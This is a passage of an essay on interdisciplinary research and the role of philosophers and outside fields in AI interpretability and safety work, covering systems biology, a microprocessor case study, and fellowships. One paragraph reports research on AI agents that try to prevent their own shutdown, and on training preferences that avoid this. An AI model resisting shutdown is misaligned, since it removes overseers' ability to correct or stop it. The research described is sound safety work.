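- *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) follows three trends over 40 years. Since they rose together, they cannot show which one, if any, caused the others.
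- *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) found little exchange between parts of biology that all simulate systems as many interacting individuals. The two interpretability communities were similar in this respect, since they used much the same methods and still overlooked each other's work.

None of these studies can show that crossing disciplines makes research better, because scientists choose their own projects. Those with secure jobs and good reputations can more easily risk an interdisciplinary project, and they might have received many citations for any project. A paper relevant to two fields also has more potential readers, so it may receive more citations without being better. A funder would have to randomly assign similar researchers or proposals to interdisciplinary and ordinary projects and follow the results for years to separate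 these effects.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of whether one field has changed another, because a paper that mentions a philosopher once in its introduction counts the same as one that builds its experiment on the philosopher's argument. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) tries to correct this for papers that combine NLP with computational social science. It classifies the purpose of each citation and considers this together with the section where the citation appears. A similar analysis of interpretability papers could show whether philosophy influences their methods or is only mentioned in their introductions.

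### Why methods do not travel easily

Most advice on interdisciplinary research is about institutional matters such as funding rules, promotion and office locations. The philosopher of science Miles MacLeod argued in 2018 that part of the difficulty lies in scientific practice. A field adapts its concepts, equipment, standards and habits to a limited range of problems. These depend on one another, so a scientist who changes one to suit a collaborator from another field may find that the others no longer work.

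One of MacLeod's cases is systems biology, where engineers build mathematical models of the chemical networks in cells. Observers spent five years studying two laboratories and interviewing their members and partners. The modellers needed measurements from molecular biologists, but often did not know how long these would take or whether they were possible. A biologist said that measuring a certain constant for one enzyme could take about six months. Another said that modellers sometimes wanted results from a strain of cells lacking a given enzyme, though a biochemist would know that such a strain could not grow. The biologists knew too little mathematics to judge whether a simplified model was worth six months of work.

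The two groups also had different standards of evidence. The modellers trusted a model if its predictions came true. The biologists cared more about the quality of the data used to build it, and doubted the model even when it predicted well. This made them reluctant to produce the data that might have improved it. Better communication would have helped with the requests for impossible strains, but it would not have settled this disagreement, because each group's standard suited the rest of its work.

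MacLeod describes another problem, the lack of an established method. The engineers found that little of their training carried over to cells. One graduate student found that a colleague's approach did not help with her own data, and she had to work out a new one by trial and error. MacLeod accepts that such obstacles can also arise within a discipline, and he draws on a small number of cases. But these cases fit the experience with computational mechanics, which has been much harder to apply to ordinary text than to artificial sequences.

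A method can also be easy to apply in another field and give misleading results there. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

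First, they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors only carry out simple operations that one game happens to need, but a researcher who did not know the chip might have concluded that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors". Next, they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular images. They found a few, but these did not explain how the chip produced the picture. Several other standard analyses also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information.

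The study is a warning for interpretability researchers, who also disable parts of a system and look for parts whose activity matches a property. It does not prove that these methods fail on brains or neural networks, because a chip breaks more easily than either and starting up a game is a crude behaviour to explain. Researchers can also choose better behaviours, as they did for induction heads. A field that borrows a method should first try it on a system it already understands. Jonas and Kording went outside neuroscience to test its methods on a chip, and interpretability researchers can test theirs on transformers whose circuits they know.

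### Do collaborations need strong disciplines?

One conclusion from this record is that interdisciplinary work depends on the disciplines it crosses, as the sociologist Jerry Jacobs argued in his 2013 book *In Defense of Disciplines*. Disciplines train people, check the quality of their work and offer them careers. They are also broader and more open to outside ideas than their critics assume. Jacobs expects that if universities replaced disciplines with many interdisciplinary units, specialities would become narrower and more numerous.

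Rosenbloom and Forbus reach a similar view from experience in cognitive science. They call trying to make every student an expert in every discipline "a fool's errand" because it would take too long. They recommend training students fully in the methods of one discipline and giving them a working knowledge of others. They compare cognitive scientists' writing to a pidgin, a rough mixture of languages used for trade, and think it is becoming a stable language that younger researchers speak natively. A common language can therefore develop even though most people in the field still have a home discipline.

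Uzzi and colleagues' finding that the most successful papers added something unusual to a conventional base supports the same conclusion. So does the work on belief states in transformers, which depended on people who already knew computational mechanics well. But strong disciplines also create some of the obstacles. They run the committees that prefer ordinary proposals, and they reward publications in their own journals. A philosopher who spends a year on a circuit paper may have little to show when applying for jobs in philosophy departments. To supply experts for joint work, disciplines also have to give them credit for it.

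### Bringing other disciplines into AI research

MacLeod's cases suggest that Williams and colleagues' recommendations, which include reading groups, philosophers in residence and joint supervision, will not be equally effective. A reading group can correct a misuse of the word "representation", but a philosopher has to work in a laboratory to learn which experiments would take an afternoon and which would take months, or why an interpretability researcher distrusts a result that looks convincing. Residence and joint supervision are therefore probably worth their higher cost for projects that involve experiments.

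Workshops need less commitment, and they let people meet and present work that neither discipline's usual venues would accept. ICML, which hosts the mechanistic interpretability workshop, also had a philosophy workshop in 2026. Attendance figures can measure interest, but not whether anyone designed a different experiment afterwards.

Fellowships have produced clearer results. Since 2022, the organisation PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) has run a summer fellowship that matches researchers from fields such as neuroscience, ecology and physics with mentors in AI safety. It has also supported some researchers for longer as affiliates. Adam Shai, who has a background in neuroscience, was an affiliate when he and his colleagues found the fractal of beliefs inside a small transformer. Another grant had funded the beginning of that work, so PIBBSS can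 take only part of the credit.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, ran a seven-month fellowship for philosophers in 2023. The fellows included Robert Long, whose proposals led to the collaboration on introspection, and Elliott Thornley, who studied why an AI agent might resist being switched off. Thornley proved that agents with some kinds of preference that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, and proposed a different kind that should avoid this. Thornley and several co-authors then trained simple agents in a small simulated world to have the preferences Thornley had proposed. This philosophical argument led to an experiment, but the experiment was about how to train agents, not what happens inside them.

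AI companies also employ philosophers. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell leads work on the character of the company's Claude models and was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the models should think and behave. Anthropic uses it in training, so a philosopher's work directly affects the product. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, has written on which values AI systems should follow and led a report on the ethics of AI assistants. These jobs show that companies find philosophers useful, but most of the work concerns values and conduct, so it provides little evidence about whether philosophers improve interpretability.

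Each of these cases produced a paper, an experiment or a document that anyone can look up, but nobody appears to have measured how much of this work would exist without the programme. The fellowships choose people who already want to work on AI, and some of them would have done so anyway. The organisers could learn more by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, recording the projects that produced nothing, and asking the technical researchers involved which experiments they changed after talking to someone from another field. Outsiders would find it difficult to assess the influence of philosophers at AI companies even in these ways, because they see the published constitution but not the drafts, the disagreements or the versions of the model trained without it.
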